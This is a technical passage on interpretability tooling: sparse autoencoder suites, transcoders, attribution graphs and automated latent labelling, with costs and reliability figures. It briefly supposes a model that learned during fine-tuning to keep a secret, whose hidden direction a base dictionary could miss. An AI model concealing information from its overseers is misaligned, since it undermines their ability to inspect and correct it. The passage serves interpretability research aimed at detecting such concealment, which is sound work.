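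Researchers used the suite to make models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This test is weak because a latent that only makes the model apologise would also score well.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, provides software and text data for teams that want to train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used EleutherAI's sparsify library and a text sample from the group to train SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with nearly all settings at their defaults.

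Individuals have also filled gaps with smaller releases. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) covers one layer and took about four hours to make, including collecting the activations. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* covers one layer of a model that Qwen-Scope leaves out, and was trained on 200 million tokens. Gemma Scope, by comparison, used at least 4 billion tokens for each SAE. SAELens can load any SAE trained with it and uploaded to Hugging Face, so small teams can easily share their work.

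### Using a dictionary on a different model

A dictionary works only for models whose activations use roughly the same directions as the activations it was trained on. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to share directions, even if they come from the same company. A direction that mentions of the Space Needle activate in one model might relate to verbs in another, or to nothing recognisable.

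Using a dictionary with the wrong model doesn't always cause an error message. A dictionary for Gemma 2 9B fails immediately on Gemma 3 4B, because it expects 3,584 numbers per token and Gemma 3 4B produces 2,560. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both produce 4,096, so a dictionary for one will accept activations from the other and return a list of active latents that means very little.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model can often be used on the chat version too. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B by training extra SAEs on the chat model and comparing them with the base model's SAEs. They used both sets to reconstruct the chat model's activations on 1,024 answers it had written. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions made the chat model's predictions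 worse by almost the same amount with either set.

The chat-model SAEs were trained on ordinary documents with chat markers around them, not real conversations. Training them on real conversations might have increased their advantage over the base dictionaries.

The base dictionaries also did less well on the other measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

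The numerator is the SAE's total squared error, and the denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$. A score of 0 therefore means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE is no better than that guess. Scores well above zero are normal even on the right model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.23 for a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B with about 38 active latents, and 0.19 for one with about 76.

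Lieberum and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap between the two measures. Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen or weaken concepts the base model already had, and add a few new ones that matter only in chats. A base dictionary would miss the new concepts, which would raise the FVU but barely affect the model's next-token predictions.

If that is right, base dictionaries are least reliable for questions about what fine-tuning added. For example, if a team wants to know how a model learned to keep a secret during fine-tuning, the direction for the secret could be missing from the base dictionary and lie entirely in its reconstruction error. The team would then not find it by looking at the active latents.

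Transfer can also fail in particular parts of a model, such as the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma 2's chat version, the tokens that open the user's turn have much larger activations than the rest, so Lieberum and colleagues excluded these tokens when training SAEs on that model.

### How Gemma Scope 2 adapted its dictionaries to chat

McDougall and colleagues did not rely on transfer. They made a chat version of every dictionary in the suite, in four steps:

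1. They trained an SAE on the base model with ordinary pretraining text.
2. They took users' prompts from two public collections of conversations, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M.
3. The chat version of Gemma 3 answered these prompts.
4. They continued training the base SAE on the chat model's activations from these conversations.

Starting the chat SAE from the base SAE made training faster than starting from scratch. It also made the two dictionaries easier to compare. Latent 500 in the chat dictionary, for example, began as latent 500 in the base dictionary, so a researcher can compare the two to see what changed. If each SAE had started from different random values, the researcher would first have to match their latents.

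A team that has fine-tuned Gemma 3 on its own data could do the same, but it may not need to. It can run a few hundred typical prompts through its model and Google's version, then compare the released dictionary's FVU on the two. If the scores are close, the dictionary still fits most of what the activations contain. If the score is much worse on the team's model, the team can continue training the dictionary on that model's activations. Even with a good score, the dictionary may miss the one concept the team cares about, so a direct check, such as a linear probe for that concept, is still worthwhile.

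### Who uses the suites

Researchers have used the first Gemma Scope for safety work. Google DeepMind cites studies of why models hallucinate, how to uncover hidden knowledge in a model, and how to train safer models. The ARENA tutorials also used it, and the team planned to update them to the second Gemma Scope.

The Qwen Team uses its dictionaries to develop models. During fine-tuning, it penalised activity in latents for the wrong language to stop models from slipping into Chinese. Models rarely repeat themselves endlessly, so the team amplified repetition latents to produce examples of this fault for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The model then learned to avoid such repetition.

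The team also used latents to find unnecessary questions in benchmarks. It runs each question $x_j$ through a model and records the set $F(x_j)$ of latents active at the last token. A whole benchmark then covers

$$F(\mathcal{D}) = F(x_1) \cup F(x_2) \cup \dots \cup F(x_N)$$

If the first hundred questions activate nearly all the latents in this set, the remaining questions probably test much the same abilities. For example, one benchmark asks what percentage of a person's spools of thread are blue, and another asks what percentage of a person's socks are red. The method needs one model and one dictionary, whereas the direct approach requires testing many models on the full benchmark and on smaller versions of it. However, these demonstrations come from the suite's developer, Alibaba, which has an obvious interest in showing that it is useful.

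Other researchers use the suites to test SAEs themselves. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined 44 released dictionaries from the two Gemma suites, Llama Scope and an OpenAI release for GPT-2, plus six from Qwen-Scope. Training 50 dictionaries across that many models would have been a large project in itself.

Overall counts of users are hard to find. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for the Gemma Scope 2 landing page, and a download count wouldn't show how many people used the files for research. Kroonen AI's page lists nine downloads in a month, which suggests that a dictionary for one layer attracts few users even when the model is popular, but one page is weak evidence.

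### Depending on the companies that release them

Google and Alibaba made three of the four main suites, and each company covered only its own models. People outside Meta made the fourth, Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama models. Few outsiders could replace the largest suite, Gemma Scope 2, because making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor.

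These companies' decisions affect which models other people study. A small team that needs dictionaries for every layer can start immediately on Gemma 3 or Qwen3.5, but would have to train its own for most other models. Coverage can also be incomplete within a model family. Qwen-Scope has no dictionaries for Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-0.6B, the two Qwen models in the chain-of-thought study.

Suites also come out months after the models they cover. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 that December. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and its suite followed in May 2026. In the meantime, the chain-of-thought study trained its own Qwen3 dictionaries, as did Jing and colleagues for the mathematics project described earlier.

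A newer model may come out soon after a suite is released. Qwen-Scope stops at Qwen3.5, so someone who wanted dictionaries for Qwen3.8-27B had to train one for each of its 64 layers, and uploaded them as *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. Each dictionary was trained on 110 million tokens of code, so the suite is poorly suited to studying ordinary conversation.

Old dictionaries still describe old models as well as they ever did, but behaviours of interest may appear only in newer or larger models. This was one of Google DeepMind's reasons for moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. When the DeepMind team announced Gemma Scope 2, it said it had already made basic SAE research a lower priority. It hasn't ruled out another suite, but a small team planning several years of work shouldn't count on one.

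By the commodity test, the existing dictionaries do well on price, because they are free, and on independence, because Google cannot revoke the CC-BY-4.0 licence for copies people already have. They do worse on the number of suppliers, because most models have one full suite or none, and a small team can afford to train a missing dictionary but not a full suite.

This concentration arguably helps the field. If two teams test rival steering methods on layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B with the same dictionary, a difference in their results is much more likely to come from the methods than if they had used different models and dictionaries. Readers can also check claims easily. Google DeepMind's examples for Gemma 3 27B include latent 50705 in layer 53, and any reader can look at that latent and disagree about what it represents.

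Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) applies the same idea to SAE design, with a shared set of tests, an open suite of SAEs and a public browser for the results. In March 2025 its makers added more designs and tests, and some of their earlier findings changed. They kept the old results online next to the new ones so anyone could compare them.

But a shared dictionary also passes its flaws on to everyone who uses it. Google DeepMind says it trained Gemma Scope 2 differently partly to fix flaws that people had found in the first suite, and studies that relied on the first suite may have been affected by them. Sharing a model has a similar drawback, since a result that many teams reproduce on Gemma may hold only for Gemma.

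The comparability argument is therefore strongest for research that compares methods, and weaker for claims about language models in general. A team that wants to make a general claim can develop its method on Gemma 3 and then repeat the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B or a Qwen model. The second set of dictionaries is also free, so repeating the experiment mostly takes more of the researcher's time, including time to find the matching latents again.

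## Tracing computation across layers

Suppose a team has an SAE for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and gives the model the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The SAEs may show a latent for Texas active in the middle layers and one for Austin near the top, but they don't show whether the model used the Texas latent to reach Austin or went directly from Dallas to Austin. The team could switch off the Texas latent and see what changes, but it can't test every pair of latents this way.

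Calculating the connections from the weights would be quicker, but MLP sublayers make this difficult. An MLP's output isn't proportional to its input, so one latent's effect on the next layer depends on everything else in the residual stream. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP.

### Transcoders and skip transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output $y$:

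$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$ while keeping the latents sparse. Each active latent then describes a step of computation. Its encoder row holds the pattern it responds to, such as a mention of Dallas, and its decoder column holds what it adds to $\hat{y}$, such as the direction for Texas.

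Part of what an MLP does is roughly linear. A skip transcoder handles that part with an extra matrix, so that the latents only have to account for the rest:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends transcoders to anyone who plans to train more than one dictionary on a model. SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, which wastes computing time. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs on a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse sums of known vectors. The transcoder scored better on every measure at every sparsity setting, even though it has the harder task of predicting a vector that the SAE receives as input. Ordinary models aren't designed this way, so the advantage may be smaller there.

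### Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

Models often build up the same concept over several layers. Single-layer transcoders then learn several near-copies of a Texas latent, which clutter any diagram of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to merge them. A CLT's latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

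$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the strengths of the latents in layer $\ell$. Layer 3's MLP output, for example, is a sum of contributions from the latents in layers 1, 2 and 3. The loss adds up the errors of all layers, so all the layers have to be trained together.

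Crosscoders also span several layers, but they reconstruct activations rather than the MLPs' computations. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders that cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model. Each latent reads from one of the four layers and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Building one takes four steps.

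1. Replace every MLP with its transcoder. The result is only a rough copy of the model. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. They therefore add the missing part, $y - \hat{y}$, back at every layer and token as a constant called an error node. On this prompt, the repaired copy gives exactly the original output.
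2. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions.
3. Compute the direct effect of each latent $s$ on each later latent $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

4. Prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

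In step 3, $a_s$ is the strength of latent $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder row of latent $t$. $J_{\ell}$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns carry information from layer $\ell$ to $t$. With single-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term. The effects on $t$ sum to its encoder output, so the graph divides each latent's input exactly among its sources. The calculation takes one backward pass for each active latent, so long prompts need a lot of compute.

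For pruning, the program converts the effects on each latent into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs. If $\hat{A}$ is the table of these shares, the total influence along paths of any length is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots$$

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections.

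### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations traced the Dallas prompt through Gemma 2 2B. The model first activated latents for Texas, then latents that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model seems to have used both routes at once.

The following miniature version, with invented numbers, shows how to compare the routes.

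| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Texas latent | 75% "Dallas" token, 25% error |
| "Say Austin" latent | 60% Texas latent, 20% "Dallas" token, 20% error |
| Output "Austin" | 80% "say Austin" latent, 20% "Dallas" token |

The route through Texas accounts for 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36 of the influence on the output, and the two shortcuts account for another 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36. Their sum, 0.72, is the graph's replacement score, the share of influence that starts from the prompt's tokens. The other 0.28 starts from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A second measure, the completeness score, averages the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes.

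The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it with interventions. If the route through Texas matters, switching off the Texas latents should lower the score for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues describe one such test on Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and Mueller found latents that track where a clause ends in the ambiguous fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". Changing those latents changed how the model continued the sentence.

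### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

A latent in the first of $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder columns, and a latent in the last layer needs one. With $m$ latents in each layer and activations of length $n$, the decoder therefore has

$$n \, m \, \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

weights, compared with $nmL$ for a full set of single-layer transcoders. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the CLT's decoder.

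McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs with about 262,000 and 524,000 latents. These figures appear to be totals across all layers, because the team initialized the CLTs from single-layer transcoders with at most 262,000 latents each, too few to supply 524,000 for every layer. The table shows the decoder's size if the figures are totals and if they are per layer, assuming the latents are spread evenly across layers.

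| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 62 |
| Length of an activation | 1,152 | 5,376 |
| Decoder columns per latent, on average | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| Decoder weights, 262,144 latents in total | 4.1 billion | 44 billion |
| Decoder weights, 262,144 latents per layer | 106 billion | 2.75 trillion |

At equal total width, the decoder for the larger model is 11 times as big. This understates the difference in what the two models need, because the 27B model would have only about 4,200 latents per layer, which is less than the length of one activation. Matching the 1B model's ratio of latents per layer to activation length would take 2.9 million latents in total and 490 billion decoder weights. At 16 bytes per weight during training, as for the SAEs described earlier, that decoder alone would fill about a hundred 80-gigabyte cards.

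Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computing time for CLTs on two Gemma 2 models. The next table adds the rental cost at the H100 prices used earlier. It also adds the time for single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents, calculated from the number of weights.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in total | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
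| CLT, H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |
| CLT, rent | $575–741 | $10,500–13,600 |
| Single-layer transcoders, H100-hours | 29 | 342 |
| Single-layer transcoders, rent | $79–102 | $940–1,210 |

These hours assume that the cards run at half their peak speed and that the first attempt works, so real projects will take longer. Running the language model takes only about 1 per cent of the computing time for the CLT on Gemma 2 2B, but it usually takes most of the computing time for a single SAE.

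Storage can cost more than computing. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the activations from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model take up over 130 terabytes per billion tokens, which would cost about $2,600 a month at the storage price assumed earlier. They suggest keeping a small rolling buffer instead. They also found that training without any shuffling was less stable but made little difference to the final result.

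### Ways to cut the cost

Nearly all of a CLT's latents are zero on any given token, so ordinary matrix multiplication spends most of the decoder's arithmetic multiplying by zero. McDougall and colleagues instead used sparse kernels, GPU programs that fetch only the decoder columns of active latents. They found that the arithmetic then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. All the decoder columns must still be held in memory, so the team split the decoder across many chips.

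Google DeepMind also saved time by starting each cross-layer transcoder (CLT) from trained single-layer models. Its program begins at the earliest layer and picks latents to copy. After each pick, it excludes the latents in later layers whose encoder rows best match what the chosen latent writes. Otherwise the CLT would start with several copies of the same concept. Training begins with many active latents and lowers the number over 50,000 steps. Even with these savings, Google DeepMind released CLTs only for the 270-million- and one-billion-parameter models.

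Teams can now train CLTs of about that size with open code. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on one server with eight H100s, which would cost $373 to $480 to rent for that long. Rounding the stored activations to 8 bits and compressing them reduced the cache from about 20 terabytes to 4, but introduced a 12.5 per cent error in the stored values.

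Larger models still need a large developer's hardware. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B at ByteDance. Its method keeps the 360 strongest latents for each token across all 36 layers, rather than ten in each layer, so it can use more latents in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. This left 27.1 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 27.6 per cent with ten latents per layer and 32.2 per cent with JumpReLU.

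The fixed total also works well with sparse kernels, which cut the time per batch on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. At that speed, processing the full 3.2 billion tokens takes about 38 hours, or 4,900 GPU-hours, and would cost $13,500 to $17,400 on rented H100s. Zhuo and colleagues say the cost of each run kept them from going further.

They have published their CLT, so other teams don't have to pay to train it. But with 32,768 latents per layer, it has 94 billion weights, over 11 times as many as the model it describes. Holding both in memory at 16 bits takes three 80-gigabyte GPUs.

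### Open tools for making graphs

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the best-known open library for this work as Anthropic Fellows. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, say they wanted to bring together tools that were scattered across several libraries. The Dallas graph takes three lines:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
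graph = attribute(model, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in")
```

A free Google Colab GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough to trace computation across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. The library can move parts of the transcoders to ordinary memory or disk when the GPU is full.

People without a GPU can make graphs on Neuronpedia, where Decode Research built the web version. They can enter a prompt and group related latents, and for Gemma 2 2B they can also change latents to test the graph. One featured graph, for a version of the Dallas prompt, uses Google DeepMind's single-layer transcoders with 16,000 latents per layer. By the time Lindsey and colleagues published their post, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

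The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists single-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion. It also lists cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. The Gemma 3 models need an experimental mode based on nnsight, which is slower and uses more memory than the default mode. The default mode depends on HookedTransformer, the part of TransformerLens that Larson plans to remove, so *circuit-tracer* will need maintenance to stay compatible with TransformerLens.

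Teams have alternatives for most of these steps. EleutherAI wrote a separate graph library, Attribute, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* recommends EleutherAI's clt-training for people with few GPUs. Academic groups have used CLTs to study their own questions. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They found that the models used very similar latents across languages and converted them into a particular language when producing output.

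Tracing a small open model with existing transcoders and training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with about one billion parameters both pass the commodity test. A small team might manage one training run on Gemma 2 9B, but not the repeated runs needed to find good settings.

### Sparser graphs or cheaper transcoders

CLTs generally produce simpler graphs than single-layer transcoders. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a CLT's graph needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the influence on the output, though they illustrated this with a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2, using 260 prompts and roughly equal numbers of weights. CLTs generally had better replacement scores for the same number of active latents, but single-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

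CLTs also compare better when training compute is held equal instead of the number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that they match or outperform single-layer transcoders at equal compute, because a CLT needs fewer latents for the same quality. Memory is probably the bigger obstacle for a small team. The team can train single-layer transcoders one at a time on one GPU, over weeks if necessary, but an entire CLT has to fit in memory at once.

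Skip connections are a possible low-compute compromise, but the evidence on them is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved both reconstruction and graphs. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, skip connections reduced reconstruction error but didn't improve replacement scores, perhaps because the skip matrix also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, they helped overall, but less than a CLT did.

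For circuit work on Gemma 3, Google DeepMind recommends single-layer skip transcoders, and suggests 16,000 latents per layer instead of 262,000 if the computation becomes too heavy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses existing single-layer transcoders for Qwen3, with 163,840 latents each. Single-layer transcoders take less compute than a CLT and the difference in quality is modest, so most small teams should probably start with them and use a CLT only if somebody has already trained one for their model.

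### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why it moves that information. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Their graph showed that the model picked answer B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. They say this problem makes some graphs essentially useless.

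Researchers have begun to add attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include a dictionary, called LORSA, for the attention sublayers. For each attention latent, a panel lists the pairs of latents that made it attend from one token to another. This addresses the "Aunt Sally" problem directly, but it requires another set of dictionaries, which most models don't have.

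Reconstruction error hides more of the computation. Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT had an average replacement score of 0.62 on 100 prompts, so 38 per cent of the influence came from error nodes. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but Zhuo and colleagues excluded easy predictions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Larger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent of its previous value.

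Errors are worst on unusual text, which is a serious drawback for safety work. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To find such latents, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on latents active in at least one prompt of each pair. This method works when the researcher already has an idea of which prompts to compare.

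Each graph also covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not its general method of addition. Lindsey and colleagues cite separate evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of digits.

Even a graph with no errors might describe a different computation from the model's own, because transcoders are trained to match outputs, not to use the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing latents and found that the graph's predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers later but much less accurate many layers later. A CLT's graph may also show one step where the model took several, because an early latent can write directly to every later layer. For instance, it may link Dallas straight to Austin when the model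 used Texas as an intermediate step. A team whose conclusion depends on the number of steps can repeat the trace with single-layer transcoders, whose latents can't replace the computation of later MLPs.

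## Labelling and checking what a dictionary has found

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of unlabelled directions. Neuronpedia has labels for many released suites, but a team that trains its own dictionary has to produce its own. Labelling 16,000 latents at five minutes each would take one person about eight months of full-time work. Most teams use a language model to write the labels, and then have to find out how far they can trust both the labels and the dictionary.

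### How automated labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe EleutherAI's open pipeline, which has three steps.

1. Run the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of ordinary text, and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model 40 excerpts in which one latent is active. Each is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The language model writes a short explanation of what they have in common.
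3. Give the explanation and some new excerpts to a language model, and ask which ones activate the latent. The better it predicts, the higher the label's score.

For example, one latent was active in "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama 3.1 70B labelled it as words for movement or change, often a return.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. Excerpts with the strongest activations produce narrow labels that miss weaker cases, while a sample from the whole range of activations can produce labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad a label and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Some latents have too few excerpts. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent were never active in the 10 million tokens.

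There are several ways to do the third step. In detection, a language model uses the label to judge whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In the older simulation method, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates at every token, which uses at least five times as many tokens. When Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings of 81 labels, fuzzing agreed best (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

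These scores measure when a latent is active, not what it does to the output. One latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score is only 0.6 (guessing gets 0.5) because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. A team that wants to steer with a latent should therefore test its effect on the output, whatever its label.

### What labels cost

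The price of labelling $M$ latents is

$$\text{cost} = M \times t \times p$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens per latent and $p$ the price per token. Forty excerpts of 32 tokens make 1,280 tokens. With about 400 tokens of instructions and 30 for the answer, as in an earlier version of the pipeline, a label takes about 1,700. Scoring it on 100 excerpts takes 17,200 tokens by detection and 19,800 by fuzzing.

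A team can run Llama 3.1 70B on rented H100s. Each token takes 140 billion FLOPs, so a card that sustains 400 trillion per second processes a million tokens in about six minutes. That costs 27 to 34 cents at the rental prices given earlier.

| Step | Tokens per latent | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 1,700 | $7–9 | $450–580 |
| Detection | 17,200 | $73–94 | $4,600–5,900 |
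| Fuzzing | 19,800 | $84–109 | $5,300–6,800 |
| All three | 38,700 | $165–213 | $10,300–13,300 |

Scoring accounts for nearly all the cost. About 70 per cent of each scoring prompt is the same across prompts, and software such as vLLM can store and reuse the computation for that part, which would cut the total cost by about two-thirds. A team can also label only the latents active on its own prompts. Labelling and scoring 500 of them costs $5 to $7.

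EleutherAI's published prices from 2024 are lower for labels and similar for scores. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million explanations at $200. This looks too low, because their scoring costs imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens, and at that price the excerpts alone would cost $435. They report that detection scoring for 100,000 latents costs $588 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose labels scored little better. EleutherAI had earlier estimated a cost of $1,300 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 using previous methods. Those totals appear to cover only five test excerpts per latent, which is too few to give a useful score for any single label.

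*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents from Llama 3.2 1B, $5 for explanations and $45 for scores. That is about 9 cents per latent, seven to nine times the price derived above, perhaps because the study used a more expensive model or longer excerpts. Even at that rate, 16,000 latents would cost about $1,500. Labelling passes the commodity test, since the code is free, several open models can write the labels and no developer has to give permission.

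### How much the scores depend on chance

To find out what label scores depend on, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents from each of two models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a latent}}}$$

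A value near 1 means the scores reflect the latents, and a value near 0 or below means they reflect the procedure. The table gives the results for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Random sample of excerpts | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Model that writes the labels | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

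Detection scores are fairly robust to a new labelling model or wording, but a new random sample of excerpts changes their ranking almost completely. With both detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Scores can reasonably depend on the source of the texts, since a latent for programming may rarely activate on Wikipedia, but that can't explain why they change between samples from the same source.

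Average scores were much steadier. On the other model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four sources of text. A team can therefore use the average score to describe a dictionary, but should read the excerpts itself for the few latents on which its conclusions depend. It should also be wary of fuzzing, which agreed best with human judgments in the earlier comparison but was the least reliable method here.

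### Standard checks and their price

Good labels don't guarantee a good dictionary. The simplest check is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), defined earlier. Another is how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Seattle", and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 normally and 0.4 with the reconstruction, the loss rises by 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223. Researchers average this increase over many tokens.

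Neither measure shows whether individual latents match concepts. Sparse probing tests this by training a linear probe on only a few latents, for example to tell whether a text is in French. If one latent is enough, the dictionary has probably isolated the concept. SAEBench, the shared set of tests mentioned earlier, includes two versions of sparse probing and several other checks:

- RAVEL tries to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.
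- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased probe, for instance on data in which all the doctors are men, then switches off latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks that related probes still work.

Chanin ran these tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The table gives the average scores and the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each could reliably detect.

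| Test | Time on an H100 | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 5–15 minutes | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 20–40 minutes | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts unchanged | 20–40 minutes | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated labelling, 1,000 latents | mostly waiting for the labelling service | 0.839 | 0.016 |
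| SCR, 10 latents | 20–40 minutes | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 20–40 minutes | 0.025 | 0.039 |

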